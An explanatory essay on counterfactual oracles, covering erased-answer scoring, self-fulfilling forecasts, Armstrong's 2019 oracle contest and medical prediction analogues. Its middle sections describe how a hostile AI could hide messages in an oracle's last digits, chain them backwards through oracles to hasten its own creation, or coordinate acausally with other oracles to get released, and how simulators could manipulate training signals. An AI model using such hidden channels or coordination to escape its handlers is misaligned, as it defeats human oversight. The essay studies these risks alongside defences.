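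The prediction has to cover everything that might happen during the month. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a misaligned AI takes control in that time and writes the final text. If the oracle picks a text at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, the team has a 1% chance of getting the AI's text. Over 12 requests, the chance of getting at least one text written by the AI is about 11%.

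Asking for the single most likely text could be worse. The team could word an honest report in a vast number of ways, so each version has a tiny probability. A hostile AI that wants the oracle to predict its message can always write the same text, which would then have a probability of 1% and be by far the most likely. The oracle's answer would be accurate by the standard used to score it, and the team would be reading a message from an AI that doesn't yet exist in their world.

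The AI might not bother to write the message, because nobody in its own world ever reads the oracle's answer. The message can only help similar AIs in the world where the lottery let the answer through, and writing it takes some time and resources that the AI could use for its own projects.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is a thought experiment about this kind of choice. Omega, a being that is always honest and can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never see Omega again. Paying now gains you nothing, yet before the toss a policy of paying was worth

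−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950.

The hostile AI in the erased world is like someone who has seen Nesov's coin land tails. Its odds are better than the coin's, because it loses only in the rare case of erasure, while others like it gain in the common case. Let c be what the AI loses by writing the message and g the expected gain if people read it. Before a draw with a 1-in-100 chance of erasure, the policy of writing the message has an expected value of 0.99g − 0.01c, which is positive if g is more than c/99.

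Decision theories differ on whether to pay. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent refuses if it follows causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, or evidential decision theory, which also counts what a choice indicates. An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss. The threat can arise only if a future AI reasons in something like the updateless way, and the oracle's designers have no control over that.

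Even an updateless AI might not pay. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If p is the chance of meeting this being instead of Omega, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about a third. The choice therefore depends on an estimate of how common each kind of being is. An AI considering bargains with other possible worlds faces the same uncertainty, but this is weak reassurance, because writing a text takes very little effort for a system that already controls everything around it.

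### A message passed backwards

Armstrong, drawing on a forum user's objection, described how a hostile AI could influence numerical forecasts too. If such an AI arises in an erased episode before the outcome is known, it can set the outcome to match the oracle's stored answer. It would do this only for answers containing a hidden message that would lead people who read it to build a hostile AI sooner. The oracle could put the message in the last digits, where it would hardly affect accuracy.

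In the noisy version of the company example, even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 1. A 1% chance that the outcome will match exactly cuts this to 0.99, while changing the answer by 0.0005 adds only 0.00000025. The oracle therefore gains from including the message and needs no unusual decision theory, but the AI has to be willing to reward it.

The process could repeat. Suppose one oracle forecasts two days ahead, and its message causes a hostile AI to appear a day earlier. That earlier date may fall within the range of an oracle that ran the day before, whose message could make the AI appear earlier still, and so on. Armstrong called this a bucket chain. He first thought it could hasten a hostile AI but not create one, then added that oracles able to coordinate could create one directly.

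This can happen only if the AI is likely enough to arise within the forecast period, can read the stored answer and cares about a world it can't observe. The message also has to fit in the digits that people see. Armstrong considered the problem hard to solve completely, and most of the proposed defences try to prevent one of these conditions from holding.

Short forecasts leave less time for a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a month, spread evenly, the chance in any given hour is about 1 in 72,000. Armstrong suggested allowing longer answers from oracles that forecast only minutes ahead. He also noted that if everyone agreed on a date that no forecast may cross, a chain of forecasts could not pass it. Under either rule, people would lose the long-range forecasts they would probably value most, and the second rule needs worldwide agreement.

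Another idea is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an answer that forecasts N days ahead is erased. The oracle predicts what happens in erased episodes, and no oracle runs during them, so no message can enter from a later episode. A hostile AI could still pass back one message of its own, but not a chain of them. The forum user who raised the problem considered this a big improvement and suggested compensating clients through "erasure insurance", which would be cheap because erasures are rare.

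The time lost to pauses depends on the number of draws. With a 30-day oracle and one draw a day covering all questions, a firm would get about 100 days of use between erasures and then wait 30, so the oracle would be idle about 23% of the time. If each of 100 daily questions had its own draw, 63% of days would include an erasure and the firm would rarely be able to use the oracle.

Armstrong also proposed guarding the oracle. If a hostile AI seemed about to take over, the handlers would destroy the oracle without rewarding it, so the AI would have to seize the oracle's box before they could act. Guarding the oracle may be easier than guarding against the hostile AI directly, because the handlers design the oracle's shutdown system and can test it in advance.

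### Narrow answers

Limiting what the oracle may say is probably the most practical defence. Suppose the team asks only whether a research project has more than a 20% chance of succeeding within a month, and a hostile AI has a 1% chance of controlling the reply in the erased world. If the oracle says yes, the chance of success without a hostile AI is at least 19%. If it says no, that chance is at most about 20.2%. The AI can therefore change the answer only when the chance of success without it is already close to 20%.

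The same limit applies to averages. If a share price must lie between 0 and 100, an AI with a 1% chance of controlling it can move the expected price by at most 1. If the oracle rounds its answer to a whole number, the AI can therefore change that answer by at most one step. The AI could pass much more information through an unrounded answer. A forum participant proposed generalizing this limit with a rule, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, that would cap how far any unlikely event can shift an answer. Another replied that the rule seemed to exclude many of the uses that made such oracles attractive. One example is getting a month's research in a single document.

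The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is designed to return only the probability that a statement is true, and it treats a document as a record of what the author claimed. The team could ask it whether a drug works instead of what next month's report will say, and it would then treat a false report by a hostile AI as one more claim to explain. But code that used the predictor's answers to assemble the most probable report word by word would recreate the original problem.

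Short answers that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but whose question has 1,024. The designers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If neither half can be scored alone, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message that gets them both released. The paper's remedy is to score and shut down the first oracle before starting the second. This example uses low-bandwidth oracles, which earn rewards when people read their answers. Counterfactual oracles gain nothing in the world where people read the combined message, so they wouldn't have this reason to cooperate.

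### Oracles that coordinate without communicating

Counterfactual oracles could still have a reason to cooperate if their erasures are separate. Alice's and Bob's oracles both do better if the first bank fails, as does a single oracle whose two answers have separate draws. Each oracle's expected squared error is about 0.019 if both answer 0.98, and 0.0475 if both answer 0.05.

Neither oracle can reach that outcome by changing only its own answer. While Bob's oracle answers 0.05, the bank has a 5% chance of failing in every episode where Alice's oracle is scored, so the best answer for Alice's oracle is also 0.05. But if the two oracles are alike and each expects the other to reason as it does, Alice's oracle might treat its choice as settling both answers and pick 0.98. Researchers call this acausal coordination because neither oracle sends the other a message or affects what the other does.

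Rubi and Johannes hope training will produce oracles that consider only what their answers cause, since the outcomes in the training data don't depend on the oracle's predictions. But such data can't expose an oracle that coordinates only when it would gain. They also think coordination could undo the benefit of an oracle that cares only about its current question, because the oracle might accept a worse answer now as part of a pattern in which its past and future copies help each other.

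In Armstrong's more dangerous version, each oracle hides the design of a hostile AI in its answer, and the AI rewards the other oracle. Suppose the reward for release is 1 and a manipulative answer scores 0 if both answers are erased. With separate 1-in-100 draws, an oracle that joins the scheme expects 0.99 when its answer is erased, compared with 0.9525 for an honest answer about the first bank. A shared draw removes this gain because both answers are erased together. But a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a shared draw, or even having only one oracle, isn't enough unless the oracle is sure of it. Otherwise, it might design an AI that looks for other oracles to reward.

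A commenter on Armstrong's paper described a version that doesn't need erased answers. An oracle might reason that if it sends K, the output that gets oracles released, earlier oracles like it probably did too. One of them may already be free and about to release it in the moments before shutdown. Sending K doesn't change what the earlier oracles did, but it makes the oracle more confident that they sent K.

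Armstrong thinks it would not be enough to build oracles that consider only the causal effects of their answers, because the designers may not control every other oracle. Bob's oracle could commit to 0.98. If Alice's oracle can predict this, it also expects a run whenever its own answer is erased, so ordinary causal reasoning makes 0.98 its best answer.

In Armstrong's proposed solution, Alice's oracle first assumes that it, and anything that reasons as it does, will produce a harmless default such as a blank. It works out what every other oracle would do in that case, then treats those answers as fixed and chooses its own best answer. For the first bank, Bob's oracle would respond to a blank with 0.05, so Alice's oracle also answers 0.05 and the scheme fails.

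Reasoning in two steps makes an oracle somewhat less accurate. In the company example, leaving aside the rare double erasures, Bob's oracle would respond to a blank with 10, so Alice's oracle answers 13. But Bob's oracle can predict that answer, and it publishes 14.8. When Alice's answer is erased, the company therefore makes 15.88, well above the 13 her oracle estimated. Armstrong accepts this loss of accuracy because the rule makes the oracle refuse every bargain. He also warns that Alice's oracle would have to recognise a bluff, for example if some earlier system had built Bob's oracle to always answer 0.98. And an AI that reasons in two steps would tend to design a successor that doesn't, so the designers would have to make sure that training and self-modification left the rule in place.

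### A simulated training signal

The two-step rule also requires the oracle to know which oracle it is, and it might not. Wei Dai's list of remaining problems includes a hostile party capturing the source of the outcomes. It also includes an oracle concluding that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change its training signal at some chosen moment. The real oracle and the simulated ones have the same evidence, so they give the same answer, and the simulators could use this to influence the real world.

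Suppose the oracle assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, where the simulators would record a profit of 90 for the company, and a 1% probability to being in the real world, where the company would make 10. Its best answer is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 10 = 89.2. Erasing the answer doesn't prevent this error, because the simulators can set the recorded profit without anyone reading the answer.

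Armstrong suggested telling the oracle to behave as if it were the one in this box, at this time, answering this question. A commenter asked how designers could do that with a trained network, since the simulators could include the same instruction in their simulations. Another commenter suggested giving simulated worlds a prior probability of zero, but that works only if the designers can set the prior directly, which they can't do with ordinary training.

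Erased episodes provide some evidence against such a simulation. Each time the recorded profit is normal, the oracle has reason to lower the probability that simulators interfere with questions of that kind. But the simulators could leave a thousand routine questions alone and interfere only with one that matters, and the earlier episodes would give the oracle no evidence against this.

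## Which questions the erased value helps to answer

Heitzig objects that the erased value describes the wrong world for anyone who has read it, but how much this matters depends on the question. If p is the erased value and r is the reaction function, a reader who treats the answer as a forecast makes an error of

r(p) − p.

The error is zero for the return of a comet and large for a bank that a regulator might rescue.

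| Question | Erased value, p | Actual outcome, r(p) | Error | How a reader can use the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bank | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | As a forecast |
| Company | 10 | 13 | +3 | As a forecast, after adding 30% |
| Startup | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 | As a baseline, if the founder can estimate her investors' reaction |
| Bank with a possible rescue | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 | As a warning |
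| Weaker bank | 0.55 | 0.99 | +0.44 | Only in private, because publishing it starts a run |

Alice can correct the error if she knows how people react. She needs to know r only at the number she has just read, whereas finding a self-fulfilling forecast requires knowing the whole function. Past records may be enough. In the company example, every published answer was followed by a profit 1.3 times as large, so Alice can read 10 and expect 13 without any theory of how investors behave. She has to keep the corrected figure to herself, because if she publishes 13, the company will make 14.8. The records also cover only the kinds of answer the oracle has given before. If it has never published a forecast above 50% for a bank, they contain nothing about the run that such a forecast would cause.

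Alice may not need to correct the erased values if she only wants to choose between options. Publishing a forecast raises each company's profit by 30%, so the erased values put the 26 companies in the right order even though almost all of them are too low. The order can change if people react more strongly to some answers than to others. Suppose one bank has an erased value of 0.60 and a regulator who will step in, and another has an erased value of 0.30 and no regulator. The second bank is in more danger once people have read both answers, even though its erased value is lower.

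### Warnings that stop being true

Holtman wants an oracle's predictions about risks to be self-negating, because a good warning stops being true once someone acts on it. If a regulator reads that each of 100 banks has a 0.60 probability of failing and rescues them all, about 5 will fail instead of 60. The answers were badly wrong as forecasts, but the difference of about 55 is the number of failures that the warnings prevented.

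An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answers has trouble giving such warnings. Suppose it has to list next month's burglaries and the police read the list. Every listed burglary they prevent counts as a mistake, so the oracle scores best by listing the burglaries they will fail to stop. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to leave out the preventable burglaries, which the police most need to know about.

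A low answer is harder to interpret, because the erased value estimates the risk without this particular warning, and people may still be taking precautions for other reasons. Suppose the regulator already rescues 9 out of 10 banks of this kind without consulting any oracle. The erased value is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105. If she concludes from this that the bank is safe without a rescue and doesn't intervene, the risk is 0.60.

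She would do better to ask for two numbers, the risk if she steps in and the risk if she doesn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes questions like these, which assume that someone takes a predefined mitigating action. But to learn the answers from erased episodes, the oracle needs some in which she stepped in and some in which she didn't. If she usually stays away from the healthier banks, the two groups will differ in more than whether she stepped in.

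Showing depositors the honest forecast of 0.55 starts a run on the weaker bank. The same paper suggests using a second copy of the predictor to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer might cause harm. This could prevent the run, but the second copy would have to predict how depositors react to the forecast, which the counterfactual oracle never had to do.

### Someone has to measure the outcome

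Some questions need preparation because a program has to score the erased answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased. Otherwise there is no result to compare the answer with, and the oracle has no incentive to give one answer rather than another.

This could still save money. If a drug company asks about 100 drugs and 1 answer in 100 is erased, it pays for about one trial and reads 99 estimates. But it has to test the drug whose answer was erased, even if that drug looks hopeless. If its scientists cancel the trials they consider a waste of money, the oracle will learn only from drugs they thought worth testing, and its estimates will be too optimistic for the drugs they would have rejected.

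The erased value is least useful when the outcome depends mainly on what the reader does with the answer. Suppose a foundation asks which research projects will succeed and funds only those the oracle recommends. When the answer is erased, the foundation funds nothing and every project fails, so the oracle correctly predicts failure for all of them.

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), which announced a prize competition for good questions, described a way round this. The foundation commits to funding two randomly chosen teams whenever the answer is erased, and to comparing their results after a year. It then asks the oracle which team would most reliably outperform a randomly chosen rival. Scoring is very rare in Armstrong's example, which has a million candidate projects. A particular team has a 1 in 500,000 chance of being one of the two, so if 1 answer in 100 is erased, the foundation could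 test the oracle's recommendation about once in 50 million questions.

One contest entry, written for the low-bandwidth oracle, suggests a remedy. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge each would produce. A program picks three at random, people carry them out, and independent experts rank the results. The oracle scores if its ranking of those three agrees with the experts' ranking. Any three experiments can test a complete ranking, so a foundation that used this method would get a score from every erased episode. The people doing the experiments also don't know which one the oracle favoured.

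### The 2019 contest

Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions. He allotted $350 to the best question for each of the two designs, counterfactual and low-bandwidth, and $300 to interesting ideas that didn't quite work. He warned that a counterfactual oracle's answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". Contestants posted their entries as comments by 31 August 2019. Armstrong later asked them to state how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome, since the oracle had to receive its score before the episode ended.

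*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020) reports that Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize. According to Armstrong, the best entries used the oracle to find out what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. In Wei Dai's main example, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period if nobody sees its answer. If the answer is erased, researchers write as usual, and a program measures how closely the predicted posts resemble the ones that readers voted highest. If it is not erased, researchers can read the predicted posts immediately and start on the work that would follow them.

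This answer fails completely as a forecast, because nobody will write a post that everyone has already read. That hardly matters, since a sound argument stays sound even if nobody goes on to write it. The researchers can then ask for the following month's posts, and the oracle will predict what they would write after reading the first batch.

The program that measures resemblance could weaken the results. If the researchers might take either of two approaches, the best-scoring text may be a vague one that resembles both, much as 50 is the best estimate of a price that will be either 10 or 90. Wei Dai also recognised that an oracle might find text that exploits the program. Another AI might have written some of the predicted posts to manipulate readers, so Wei Dai suggested predicting a research team's private forum instead.

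Other contestants found different uses for the gap between the two worlds:

- **Debate practice.** The oracle predicts a political debate, the candidate prepares for it, and the oracle predicts the debate again, until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure happens. With erasures 1 time in 100, there is an 18% chance that 20 rounds of practice will include one.
- **A citizens' assembly.** The oracle predicts how an assembly of randomly chosen citizens would vote after months of discussion, as 99 people did in Ireland on abortion. The contestant thought this more suitable for testing an oracle's moral judgment than for making laws.
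- **A delayed alert.** The oracle chooses when to warn a research team that continuing would be useless or dangerous. If the alert is erased, the team says at the end when it would have liked to receive one, and the oracle's penalty is the square of the difference in time.

The delayed alert is clever because nobody reads anything until it arrives. Until then, events are the same as in an erased episode, so the prediction can't have become outdated. But the team doesn't learn of an erasure until the end, so in 1 episode out of 100 it is relying on an alert that will never come.

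Wei Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize, for proposing to ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. The other winner, William_S, proposed giving the oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible criticisms, and asking which criticism would be most worth pursuing. The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to the forum user who had found the bucket-chain problem and argued that nobody should use counterfactual oracles that give long answers.

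Hubinger won $50 for a scheme in which a person answers each erased question by asking the oracle smaller questions. A program then compares the person's answer with the oracle's hidden answer to the same question. Wei Dai worried that the oracle would choose its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Scoring the oracle only when all of those answers are erased too would prevent this, but then the person would get no help. If every question leads to five smaller ones, through four levels, people would have to answer 781 questions themselves.

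Christiano, who also won $50, objected to the reasoning that the contest encouraged. Contestants argued that manipulation wouldn't raise the oracle's reward and concluded that the oracle wouldn't manipulate anyone. Christiano wanted them to show instead that training would find a system that doesn't manipulate people. The objection applies to every entry, since a good question doesn't help if training produces an oracle with other aims.

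### Attacks that would destroy the scorer

One entry proposed asking the oracle to predict crimes so that the police could prevent them. Its author pointed out that the oracle can't usefully predict a crime that disables the oracle or the machinery that scores it. Wei Dai noted the same problem with predicting disasters and warned that it could give people a false sense of security.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack on the building, and half of all attacks would destroy the scorer. The oracle then receives a score only if there is no attack (80%) or an attack that leaves the scorer intact (10%). Its best answer for the chance of an attack is therefore 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If every attack would destroy the scorer, its best answer is zero, however likely an attack is.

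A participant suggested scoring the oracle in advance. As soon as it answers, it receives the score its answer would earn if an attack happened. If the deadline passes without an attack, the program replaces this with the score for no attack. If an attack destroys the scorer, the right score is already in place. The reply was that this might work for an oracle programmed to maximize its reward, but not for one that learns from experience, because only oracles that survive keep learning.

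Even so, the answer of 11% is a useful warning, as long as its readers remember that it counts only failed attacks. The participant also proposed a more ingenious method, which uses the missing cases as evidence. Whenever an answer is erased, the handlers toss a coin to choose between a strong guard, which stops every attack, and a weak one, which stops none. They then ask the oracle for the probability that they chose the strong guard. If there is no danger, the answer is 50%. A higher answer is a sign of danger, even though the oracle never has to predict its own destruction. For example, if there is a 20% chance of an attack, the scorer survives in all the cases with a strong guard but only 80% of those with a weak one, so the best answer rises to about 56%.

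### How far reading shifts outcomes

Designers can use the erasure lottery to measure the error by comparing the average outcome in erased episodes with the average in episodes where people read the answer. The difference is the average effect of reading. Detecting a small effect takes a great many episodes, though.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, studied a similar test for yes-or-no predictions. Before anyone trains a model, a coin toss decides which prediction each case receives, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes of the two groups. If s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them, the number of cases needed in each group is about

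N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²).

Distinguishing a 60% risk of failure from a 5% risk takes about 6 banks in each group, while distinguishing 5% from 6% takes about 4,000. With groups of these sizes, the test will still miss the difference roughly half the time, because the expected result only just counts as significant. An erasure lottery produces groups of very unequal size, so with erasures 1 time in 100, distinguishing 5% from 6% would take about 220,000 questions. In simulations by Gower-Winter and Krempl, even 10,000 cases in each group were too few when the two rates were nearly equal.

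Experiments with people show larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. In the five-round game from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The AI's predictions were fixed, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last because of the 101 players for whom it always predicted two boxes.

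The researchers describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler possibility is that those players just learned which choice paid better. Box B was always empty for them, so taking it alone paid nothing, while taking both boxes paid $1. The prediction affected them by setting their rewards, which a forecast of a company's profit can also do, though less directly.

In the same paper's first experiment, 200 people played once and chose before learning the prediction. When they believed an AI had made it, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in the box. So people can react to the existence of a prediction they haven't seen. If they know that an oracle has forecast their behaviour, the erased value will include this reaction, because erasing the answer leaves them knowing that there was one.

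Medicine offers much larger samples. Doctors use risk calculators to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. To make that decision, they need to know a patient's risk without treatment. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tested two calculators on the records of 193,885 Californians aged 40 to 75 who had not recently taken statins when the study began. Over the next ten years, 48.8% of them filled at least one statin prescription. The table covers the patients to whom each calculator gave a 7.5% to 10% risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease within ten years.

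| Calculator | Average predicted risk | Observed, all patients | Observed, no statins | Observed, statins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PREVENT (2023) | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| PCE (older) | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |

PREVENT better predicts what happened to these patients as a group, many of whom received treatment. The older calculator predicts almost twice the risk observed in the whole group, but its predictions are close to the observed risk for those who never took statins. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to prescribe statins, and Lee and colleagues warn that relying on PREVENT alone could leave people at high risk untreated. Someone who only compared predictions with outcomes would choose PREVENT, just as customers who compare published records would reject a counterfactual oracle.

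The gap between 13.5% and 6.1% is not purely the effect of statins, because doctors and patients chose who would take them. The way the study sorted patients probably also exaggerates the gap, because someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill a prescription beforehand and so was more likely to count as untreated. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of reading a PREVENT score, since the calculator didn't exist for most of the study.

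*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a more direct approach, in which a model estimates a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Ideally, researchers train such models on data from randomised trials, but they can also use ordinary medical records if they adjust for the differences between treated and untreated patients.

The adjusted estimates don't always differ much from ordinary ones. In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) analysed 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. They simulated what would have happened if none of the men had had the operation, and used the results to re-estimate each man's risk of the cancer spreading within five years. Only 11.6% of the men moved to a different risk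 band, 7.1% to a higher one and 4.5% to a lower one.

The simulation also implied that many more men would have died of other causes without surgery. Zugna and colleagues think this is probably because surgeons chose healthier patients and the study's adjustments didn't fully remove that difference. An erasure lottery avoids this problem when the question is what happens if nobody reads the answer. A doctor couldn't use it to learn what happens if nobody operates, because the lottery decides who reads a forecast, not who has surgery.
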